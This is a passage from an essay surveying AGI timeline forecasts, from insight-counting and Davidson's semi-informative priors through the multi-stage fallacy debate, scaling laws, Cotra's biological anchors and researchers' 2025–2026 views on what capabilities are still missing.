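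Epoch AI's staff rated five forecasting models by how likely each one's assumptions were to be essentially accurate. They gave the insight model 0.03 out of 1, Cotra's model based on the brain and evolution 0.50, and Davidson's model 0.28.

### Is the rate steady, and are the insights equal?

Epoch AI pointed out that the straight-line forecast could be wrong in either direction. The rate of discovery will fall if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and rise if more money and people speed up the work.

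In the 17% example, if the total number of discoveries grows by 1.5% a year, researchers make 1.5 discoveries in the first year and slightly more each year after that. The median wait then drops from 200 years to 92. If the total grows by 4% a year, the wait drops to 35. If the yearly rate of discovery instead halves every 30 years, researchers would make only about 65 more discoveries, however long they worked, and the chance of ever reaching AGI would be about 22%.

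A list of past discoveries is also likely to make a rising rate of discovery look steady. People often need years to see which ideas mattered, so a list compiled in 2018 probably leaves out more of the important ideas from the 2010s than from the 1980s.

Counting all insights equally does not necessarily distort the forecast. Some items on any such list will turn out to be irrelevant to AGI, as Deep Blue's search methods mostly were. But the formula depends only on the ratio of n to r, so if half the insights of every decade were irrelevant, both numbers would halve and the forecast would stay the same. Equal counting would cause an error if the share of useful insights had changed over time, or if one discovery were worth fifty others. The transformer may be such a discovery, since nearly all the leading language models of the 2020s use it.

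A more serious problem is the assumption that insights must still be missing because AGI does not exist yet. Researchers could already have all the ideas they need but lack the computing power to apply them. The formula gives this possibility zero probability, so anyone who thinks existing methods are enough has no reason to accept its result, whatever values they choose for n, r and a.

### Years of failure as evidence

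If the rate r has been exactly steady for T years, n equals r × T and the formula becomes 1 − (T/(T + t))ᵃ. A forecaster then needs to know only the age of the field, not the list of discoveries. In the illustration T is 67 years, about how long people had been working on AI in 2018.

Davidson took this simpler approach in the report that imagines someone isolated since 1956. He treated each year of research as a trial that might have produced AGI and didn't. He started from the rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record and then takes the proportion of successes. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of success next year is 1/66. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82, or about 0.8, so the chance of AGI by then is about 20%.

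Davidson rejected this answer because Laplace's rule begins with a 50% chance of success on the first trial. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the founders of the field in 1956 should then have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. Davidson replaced Laplace's fixed starting point with choices that a forecaster can argue about:

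- First-trial probability (f): the chance of success in the first year of serious research.
- Virtual successes (v): how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. A higher number means that each failure changes it less.
- Start time: the year from which failures count as evidence.
- Trial definition: what counts as one attempt.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is v/(v/f + n), where f is the chance of success on the first trial and v is the number of virtual successes. If f = 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the estimate to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

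Davidson chose f by looking at how long other ambitious technologies and well-known mathematical conjectures had taken, and favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100. With f = 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956, the chance for the next year is 1/364 and the chance by 2036 is about 4%. This is the same curve as the insight formula with a = 1 and T = 363.

The figure changes if trials are measured by research labour or computing power instead of calendar time. Both were growing quickly, so either measure puts more trials in the years before 2036.

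| What counts as one trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the most compute used to develop one system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

These are chances of AGI by 2036. Davidson got the overall estimate of 8% by giving each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and putting the other 10% on AGI being impossible. The overall estimate for 2100 was 20%. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it is far away. A forecaster who gives much less than 5% by 2036 must have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

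When Davidson required several achievements instead of one, he gave each its own first-trial probability. If AGI needs one achievement, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI is 9% in the first ten years and also 9% between 2020 and 2036, given that it has not arrived by 2020. If AGI needs two such independent achievements, the chance in the first ten years falls to 0.8%, but the later chance falls only to 5%, because researchers may already have finished one of the two by 2020.

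The method's weakness is that it leaves out everything a person could learn by looking at AI systems. In 2022 Epoch AI listed as one drawback that the method's near-term probabilities were too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Systems have since improved so quickly that the omission may now make the forecast too low. Davidson presented the figure as a starting point for forecasters to adjust as they learn more.

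### Ten events and a product of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the opposite approach and listed specific events that would all have to happen. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest that asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They called this "transformative AGI" and took human cost to mean $25 an hour. This target is stricter than Davidson's because it includes physical work.

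The table gives the events and probabilities as printed. Each probability is conditional on the events above it, and the last column gives the running product.

| Event | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| We invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| We invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| AGI inference costs drop below $25/hr (per human equivalent) | 16% | 3.8% |
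| We invent and scale cheap, quality robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| We massively scale production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| We avoid derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| We avoid derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| We avoid derailment from wars | 70% | 0.5% |
| We avoid derailment from pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| We avoid derailment from severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest probability, 16%, concerns inference (running a system after training it). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it on estimates of how much computation a brain does. They thought reproducing the effect of one signal at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, might take about a million arithmetic operations. At that rate, matching a person would cost far more than $25 an hour on any hardware they expected soon.

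They included faster learning because an AGI that appeared in 2038 would have only a few years before the deadline to master almost every job. Sanders argued that AlphaZero could learn chess quickly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who has won. Neither is true of driving, so companies had to put fleets of cars on real roads and pay people to supervise them, and by his account the cars were learning more slowly than teenagers do.

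That comparison has since weakened. By 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, though this took well over a decade and billions of dollars. Sanders was right that learning from the real world is slow, but the example now shows a long delay rather than a lasting obstacle.

The essay gave a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, though it is often misremembered as claiming that AGI is very far off. That is about double Davidson's 20% and nearly three times the insight model's 15%, even though the target is harder. Sanders guessed, without much thought, at about 3% by 2053, because ten more years would leave time to build chip factories, make algorithms cheaper and collect slow real-world data. Most of the 0.4% is therefore a judgement about what people can build in twenty years, and is little evidence of whether they will ever find the missing ideas.

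### Steps that can replace one another

The essay drew long replies, several of them from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His main objection was that the essay treats each listed event as a separate requirement, when progress on one can make up for a shortfall in another. For example, better algorithms reduce the computing a system needs, which makes up for expensive chips, and a more capable AI can do useful work with clumsier robots.

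Christiano illustrated the problem with a sum of five independent quantities, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. The total has a 50% chance of being above its average, but someone who required all five quantities to be above average would put that chance at only about 3%.

Sanders replied that they had multiplied the chance of each event given the earlier ones, not the separate chances that the analogy suggests. Christiano answered that this did not help, because the error was requiring every quantity to pass. Christiano is right about the structure, since multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact answer when every event is necessary, but too low an answer when AGI could arrive without one of them.

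Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated the objection. They wrote that they had described the steps generically, so that almost any route to transformative AGI would require them. Their one strong assumption about the route was that the systems would run on ordinary semiconductor chips from expensive factories. For chip production, they had also averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs, which allows for some of the trade-off that Christiano described.

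Christiano also disputed the brain estimate, arguing that if a biological synapse really did the work of a million operations, existing vision programs and walking robots should have been impossible on the computers they used. Sanders denied that the essay implied this, but conceded that the estimate might be ten to a hundred times too high. He thought correcting it would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That would raise the final figure to between 0.7% and 0.9%, and even raising the 16% to 100% would give only 2.5%.

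Other critics looked for events that the list had counted twice or had left out:

- Taiwan: much of the 30% risk from war came from the danger to chip factories there. But the probability assumes that companies have already expanded chip production enormously, which would probably leave the world less dependent on Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and said they might have anchored on today's distribution of factories.
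- Depressions: the estimate began from a rate close to the historical one. A critic doubted that a severe depression would be as likely in a world where AI was already doing a large share of the work, and noted that past financial crises had not visibly slowed the growth of AI models or the improvement of chess programs.
- Favourable shocks: the list had five ways for events to delay AGI and none for them to speed it up, such as an international race or an expensive AGI that makes scientific discoveries.

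One critic estimated the effect of favourable shocks that the forecast left out. If there are three, each with a 5% chance of putting the world on track when it otherwise would not be, together they have a 14% chance of doing so, and the final estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each shock, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such scenarios was very reasonable and led to much higher numbers. The critic accepted that if the world would otherwise miss the deadline by decades, a lucky event is unlikely to make up the difference. The 14% is therefore too high if taken literally, but the exercise shows that a forecast as low as 0.4% depends on confidence that no event outside its list of steps can matter much.

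Christiano thought the largest omission was AI that automates research and development, which he expected to shorten the time to AGI dramatically. Sanders agreed that they differed most on how fast AI would improve itself. He reasoned that if AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, the company would have the equivalent of 800. He thought this would help, but researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Critics replied that AI would also work around the clock and that companies could copy it at will.

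### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers dismissed the essay as an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had named this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in 2016, after seeing a political forecast go wrong.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put Trump's chance at about 75%.

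Yudkowsky accepted that a low forecast in 2015 might have been reasonable. His criticism concerned the later stages. If Trump had already won in the early states, he was evidently a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so each remaining stage should have looked easier. Yudkowsky listed three errors that people commonly make with this method:

- They use the chance of each stage as it looks today, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even people who know this rule rarely change their estimates enough, because an imagined surprise is less vivid than a real one.
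- They ignore alternative routes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.
- They prefer moderate probabilities. Ten stages at 60% each give 0.6%, while ten at 90% each give 35%. Someone who thinks 90% sounds overconfident can make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into enough stages.

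The third error bears most directly on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, and a 10% forecast would require a mean of 79%. They told readers that it would be hard to get above 10%, and admitted that multiplying any ten probabilities will almost always give a low result. Sanders also said that the small product came from their uncertainty about each event. Uncertainty about a single event may justify a figure near 50%, but multiplying ten such figures gives near-certainty that AGI will not arrive in time.

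Yudkowsky's recommendation to abandon the method goes too far. Multiplying stages cannot be an error in itself, because the rule P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) is always true. Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky called one of Kaufman's estimates "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". The estimate was of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he saw only one realistic route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted that his first version had given a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons", which he later corrected.

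Kaufman defended the method in general by arguing that listing the steps makes people think about each one and helps them avoid underestimating how long a project will take. He pointed out that businesses use it successfully to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. The arithmetic works there because businesses have data for each step. Nobody has data on how often researchers invent AGI algorithms, so the forecaster has to supply every number by judgement, and the errors Yudkowsky described can enter at each one. Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, since two cases could not settle the matter.

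Forecasters can also make the reverse error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. Someone who wants AGI to look likely can list many alternative routes and slightly overestimate the chance that each will succeed. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true figure for each is 3%, that chance falls to 26%. Routes to AGI are also rarely independent, because a shortage of chips or a general slowdown in research would hold back most of them at once.

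## 2019 to 2022: the argument that scale makes new discoveries unnecessary

The forecasters who counted insights or multiplied the odds of each step assumed that researchers still had discoveries to make. Between 2019 and 2022, others argued that researchers might already have made them, and that existing methods mostly lacked compute, the computation used to train or run an AI system. If so, a forecaster could estimate how much more compute AGI needs instead of listing missing discoveries.

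### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn from rewards. In a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that AI research had gone through the same sequence again and again over 70 years:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. The program improves, which they find satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
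4. A more general method that can use far more computation overtakes the program.

Sutton's explanation was that computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan each project as if the amount available were fixed. In the 1970s, for example, the American military research agency DARPA ran a speech recognition competition. Programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Sutton saw the same pattern in computer vision, chess and, twenty years after chess, Go.

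Chess fits Sutton's argument less neatly than he suggested, since Deep Blue's engineers also built in advice from grandmasters. The essay also supports less than people often claim. Sutton thought that search and learning were the two methods that could keep using more computation without apparent limit, but somebody had to invent them, just as somebody had to invent the statistical models that won out in speech recognition. His history is evidence about which discoveries last, but it doesn't show whether AGI needs another one.

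### What the scaling laws measure

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) supplied measurements for the argument in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of many sizes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. They scored each model by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.3.

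When a model's size and training text suit the compute available, the loss follows a power law:

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second for one day. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so a model that gave the right token a 10% chance would then give it about 13%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Doubling the number of parameters, with plenty of text, cuts the loss by only 5%.

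The gains were small for the large sums spent, but they were dependable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending over a more than millionfold range. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 also had little effect on the loss.

The formula is a fit to experiments, and nobody has derived it from theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local, because different ranges can have different slopes, and adds a floor below which the loss will not fall, however much compute is used. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use most extra compute for bigger models also needed correcting. They recommended that with ten times the compute, a model should be 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a new law, which *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) describes as similar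 in form but with different coefficients. They concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, then outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

This result could be classed as scaling or as a discovery, because the training method stayed the same but the improvement came from new knowledge rather than more spending. Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress consists of similar findings.

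### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. After reading a few examples in its prompt, it could do simple arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions from a college admissions test, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The optimists in Cremer's interviews had thought that new capabilities could appear without a new discovery, as these did.

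In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version holds that researchers need no further discoveries once they have a design that works at any size. On this view, they can keep enlarging it and more sophisticated behaviour will appear, because that behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. The weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, holds that compute is essential but researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, such as long-term memory and exploration, before they can enlarge each part.

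Gwern argued that a model learns to reason by learning to predict text more accurately. A program that guesses characters at random needs eight bits of information to correct each guess. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about five bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to three or four. Sentences begin to make sense at around two bits, and people reach about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model has to get rare and difficult things right, such as whether someone in a story who died ten sentences ago can speak. Each such improvement barely changes the average. For example, learning to match names with "he" or "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character.

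Gwern had never found this argument convincing by itself. He accepted that perfect prediction would require understanding, but a real model might need more text than exists, or its design might stop it from improving long before that point. GPT-3 mattered because it tested whether larger models would keep improving. Its loss was about 1.73, roughly what the trend in smaller models had implied. The same curve gives a loss of 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute.

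Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but this compares a figure in bits with one in natural-log units. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.7. This makes the link between loss and ability look even less predictable, since a modest improvement in prediction came with a large change in what the model could do. Gwern knew of nobody who could say what the next drop in loss would bring.

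### Cotra's single quantity

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this way of thinking to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford them.

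Cotra's main estimate multiplies three quantities: the operations a model performs for each second of its experience, the length of the tasks it must practise in training (the "effective horizon"), and the number of those tasks. She put the operations per second at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central figure for the human brain. If a model needs 10¹³ practice tasks of an hour each, training takes 10¹⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹³, or 3.6 × 10³² operations. With tasks of one second the total is 10²⁹, and with tasks of a year it is about 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

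She gave weight to six hypotheses, each with a wide spread around its centre, and to the possibility that all six were too low.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Central requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's calculation from birth to adulthood, times about 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that practises for seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
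| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that practises for hours or days | between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that practises for months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our ancestry | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | no estimate | 10% |

Training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³ operations. At 2020 prices, 10³³ operations would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. Cotra expected cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms to close that gap. She estimated a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

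This model represents most future discoveries with one number, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute required. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years, whatever the new ideas turned out to be. Forecasters combine this rate with the growth in actual compute to get effective compute, in which a method that needs half as much computation for the same result counts as a doubling.

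Suppose that AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and that companies triple both their compute and the efficiency of their algorithms every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and AGI arrives in ln(10,000)/ln(9), or 4.2 years. Now suppose that the forecaster has overlooked a discovery, without which AGI needs 1,000 times more compute than estimated. At the same growth rate, making up that factor takes another 3.1 years. When growth is this fast, even a large missing discovery delays AGI by only a few years, and it causes no delay if researchers find it as part of the usual yearly tripling in efficiency.

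The calculation fails if no amount of compute would be enough. The arrival of TAI then depends on when somebody has the missing idea, which the model does not estimate. Cotra's last row covers this case, and she assumed that it meant no TAI this century. She thought a 25% weight on it was defensible but did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

Belief in missing discoveries would enter Cotra's forecast through that choice. Her original probabilities reached 60% in about 2064, so raising the last row from 10% to 25%, and shrinking the others in proportion, would move the median from 2052 to about 2064. Raising it to 50% would leave no median before 2100.

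### Can one rate stand for every new idea?

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected both the anchors and the smooth rate in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use power so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, so the brain's total computation tells us little about how much a machine would need.

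Yudkowsky objected to the smooth rate because one new method can drastically change how much compute is needed. If the requirement halves every two to three years, it fell by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. Researchers limited to the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI result of 2021 with 50 times the compute it used. Yudkowsky thought this plainly false, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

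In comments on the essay, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of compute would let Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that more compute helps every algorithm within some range but adds little beyond it. In Xu's account, new algorithms mainly extend the range, so progress stays roughly in line with compute as long as researchers find the next algorithm in time. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and progress should hold across such different algorithms.

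Christiano compared software and hardware progress in chess. By his figures, modern software could win the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would cut the cost of that compute by far more than 1,000 times. On that task, hardware mattered more. But software looks far more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not have reached it on any realistic machine. So a discovery can cut the compute needed by a factor of 50 at one level of ability and be indispensable at a higher one. A forecaster who measures algorithmic progress only on tasks that old methods can already do will miss this second effect.

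Yudkowsky also thought AGI would probably come sooner than the model predicted, because if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find something better. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, agreed that new approaches were possible but saw no reason to be confident of one by 2040, since neural networks had been a leading contender for most of the field's history. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set rough limits. This modest defence suits a model whose estimates of one input differ by a factor of 10¹⁴.

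Yudkowsky also wrote in his essay that Hans Moravec had used the same approach in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. Moravec had expected supercomputers costing $10 million to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010. He expected $1,000 personal computers to reach that level by 2030, a date that has not yet passed.

### Which inputs proved wrong

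In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast to about 2040. This reflected two changes in her thinking, neither of which concerned a new discovery. She now thought that AI able to do most AI research would be transformative enough, because it would soon produce everything else, and that such an AI could learn mainly from short tasks.

In February 2026, Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a report card by John Crox that compared her assumptions with rates measured by Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computing, so she had in effect foreseen the boom in data centres. She had ignored that companies would also train for longer. Her large error was algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Taken together, effective compute had grown by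 a factor of about 10.7 a year, against an expected 3.6.

Cotra had based the rate on a study of image recognition. Over seven years, researchers had cut the compute needed to match a 2012 program by a factor of 44, halving it every 16 months. But that was already an easy task, and improvements come faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. She then slowed the rate further, partly because a transformative system might need separate progress in vision, language and movement. Allowing for these parallel steps made the forecast worse. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

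The table shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from GPT-3's compute in 2020 and assumes the rate stays constant. Cotra expected growth in spending to slow, so her dates were later than the middle column implies.

| Operations required, with 2020 methods | Years after GPT-3 at 3.6 times a year | Years after GPT-3 at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| 10³³ | 17.1 | 9.2 |
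| 10³⁸ | 26.1 | 14.1 |
| 10⁴¹ | 31.5 | 17.0 |

Crox put the measured rates into a later model by Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and got a date of 2030 for AGI. In his 2022 review, Alexander had changed several of Cotra's inputs at once, but some of the changes cancelled out and the median moved only to about 2065. This made the forecast look more robust than it was.

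The wrong input in Cotra's model was the rate that represented new ideas. This partly supports Yudkowsky, who had warned that her report handled new ideas badly, and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had complained that the rate rested on a single paper. But the ideas came faster than Cotra expected and in a form her model could include. Alexander saw no change since 2020 large enough to make effective compute meaningless. The nearest candidate was the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

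Alexander also ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI systems could already do tasks lasting seconds and were not transformative. This confuses the length of task a system can do with the length it must practise, which is what Cotra's horizon measures. Language models practise mostly by predicting one token at a time. With further training on longer problems, they can now do day-long software tasks, which counts in favour of short horizons.

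Nobody has built AGI, so the requirement remains untested. If training compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would pass even the evolution anchor in about 2037. If AGI still did not exist by then, that would be strong evidence for Cotra's last row, and so for a missing discovery. But growth may well slow first, because budgets cannot multiply indefinitely, and the test would then take longer.

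### Emergent abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but forecasters want to know what the next model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic such as three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

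GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the problem was its design, which reads only from left to right, and suggested a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design and 540 billion parameters, which showed that GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a missing discovery.

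Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right to score, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each token is 50%, it gets 0.1% of answers right. At 80% it gets 11%, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. The score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up, even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

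They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic and found that the improvement was smooth when nearly correct answers earned credit. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility. The choice of scoring rule does not explain every case, though. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks performance stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain threshold, even when they used a continuous measure.

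For arithmetic, a forecaster could have measured small models' accuracy on each digit, extended the trend, and estimated when whole answers would become reliable. This requires choosing the task in advance and having a partial score that is already improving. Many useful tasks have no such score. A program that almost works may be worth nothing to a customer, and nobody knows how to score a scientific idea that is almost right. Where Du and colleagues are right that an ability appears only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, a company can predict the loss of a model it has not yet built but may learn which abilities come with that loss only after training it.

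## 2023 to 2026: the discoveries still said to be missing

By 2023 few doubted that larger language models would keep getting better at predicting text, but researchers disagreed about which abilities scaling alone would never produce.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, had a panel of 24 researchers write about 17 topics, including AGI, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Of the whole sample, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies.

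The 76% often quoted as the opinion of the field comes only from respondents who chose to answer on that topic. AAAI (2025) reports that 31% of respondents answered on robots and other embodied systems, and warns that these people selected themselves. 36% answered on the topic of another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered on AGI, the 76% is based on about 150 to 170 people. The chance error for a sample that size is about seven points either way, but nobody can say which way self-selection pushed the result.

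The question's wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model while the panel was at work, and respondents had to decide whether it counted as a "current approach". They could also answer "unlikely" either because they expected companies to run out of training text or because they thought a basic idea was missing. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel itself found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, and lack the kind of memory that lets people recall particular events. It also found large gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

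### Who says what is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejects language models as a route to AGI. In Sarma and colleagues' summary of his argument, a system that only predicts the next token has no contact with the senses, cannot plan, and has no world model, meaning an internal picture of how things behave that would let it foresee the effects of an action. In 2022 LeCun proposed an alternative that learns by watching. It predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, because predicting every pixel of the next video frame wastes effort on details like leaves moving in the wind. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take several years "if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

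In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end, which surprised readers who had taken his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for them. He argued that a model trained on text learns what a person would say but never finds out what would happen if it acted. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience, as animals do, and expects them to overtake systems built on human writing, repeating the pattern in his essay.

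Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel a month later that AGI was about a decade away. He said that models could not use a computer well, handled images and sound poorly, and did not remember what people told them. He considered these problems tractable but expected them to take that long to work through. At Tesla he had learned that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. Small differences in reliability matter because errors compound. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of such jobs, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%.

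Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, had been a leading advocate of scaling. In November 2025 he said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. They do well on hard programming tests, yet a model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

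In December 2025, Hassabis wanted to push scaling as far as it would go, because he thought it would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the next month, he said breakthroughs might be needed in learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning.

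Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects most of the remaining progress toward general AI to come from existing methods. Sarma and colleagues use him as their example of a "scaling maximalist". Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and said at Davos in January 2026 that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He expects models that are good at coding and research to help build their successors.

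Both sides have a financial stake in this debate. Amodei's company sells the systems he is optimistic about, while LeCun and Sutskever have founded companies whose value depends on finding something better.

| Missing item | Who named it | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | AAAI's panel, Sutton, Karpathy, Hassabis | Products rely on saved notes |
| Long-term memory | AAAI's panel, Karpathy, Hassabis | Notes and files, which the model must reread |
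| World models | LeCun, Sutton | Better robot control, no agreed test |
| Planning | AAAI's panel, LeCun, Hassabis | Often enough for day-long software tasks |
| Reliability | Karpathy, Sutskever | Much improved, still too low for most commissioned work |
| Original ideas | Hassabis, who wants an AI that could invent general relativity | Proofs of open conjectures, but little originality in everyday research |

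Every item in the table is a capability. The critics assume, as Russell did in 2019, that each one requires a discovery, while the optimists assume that training will produce most of them.

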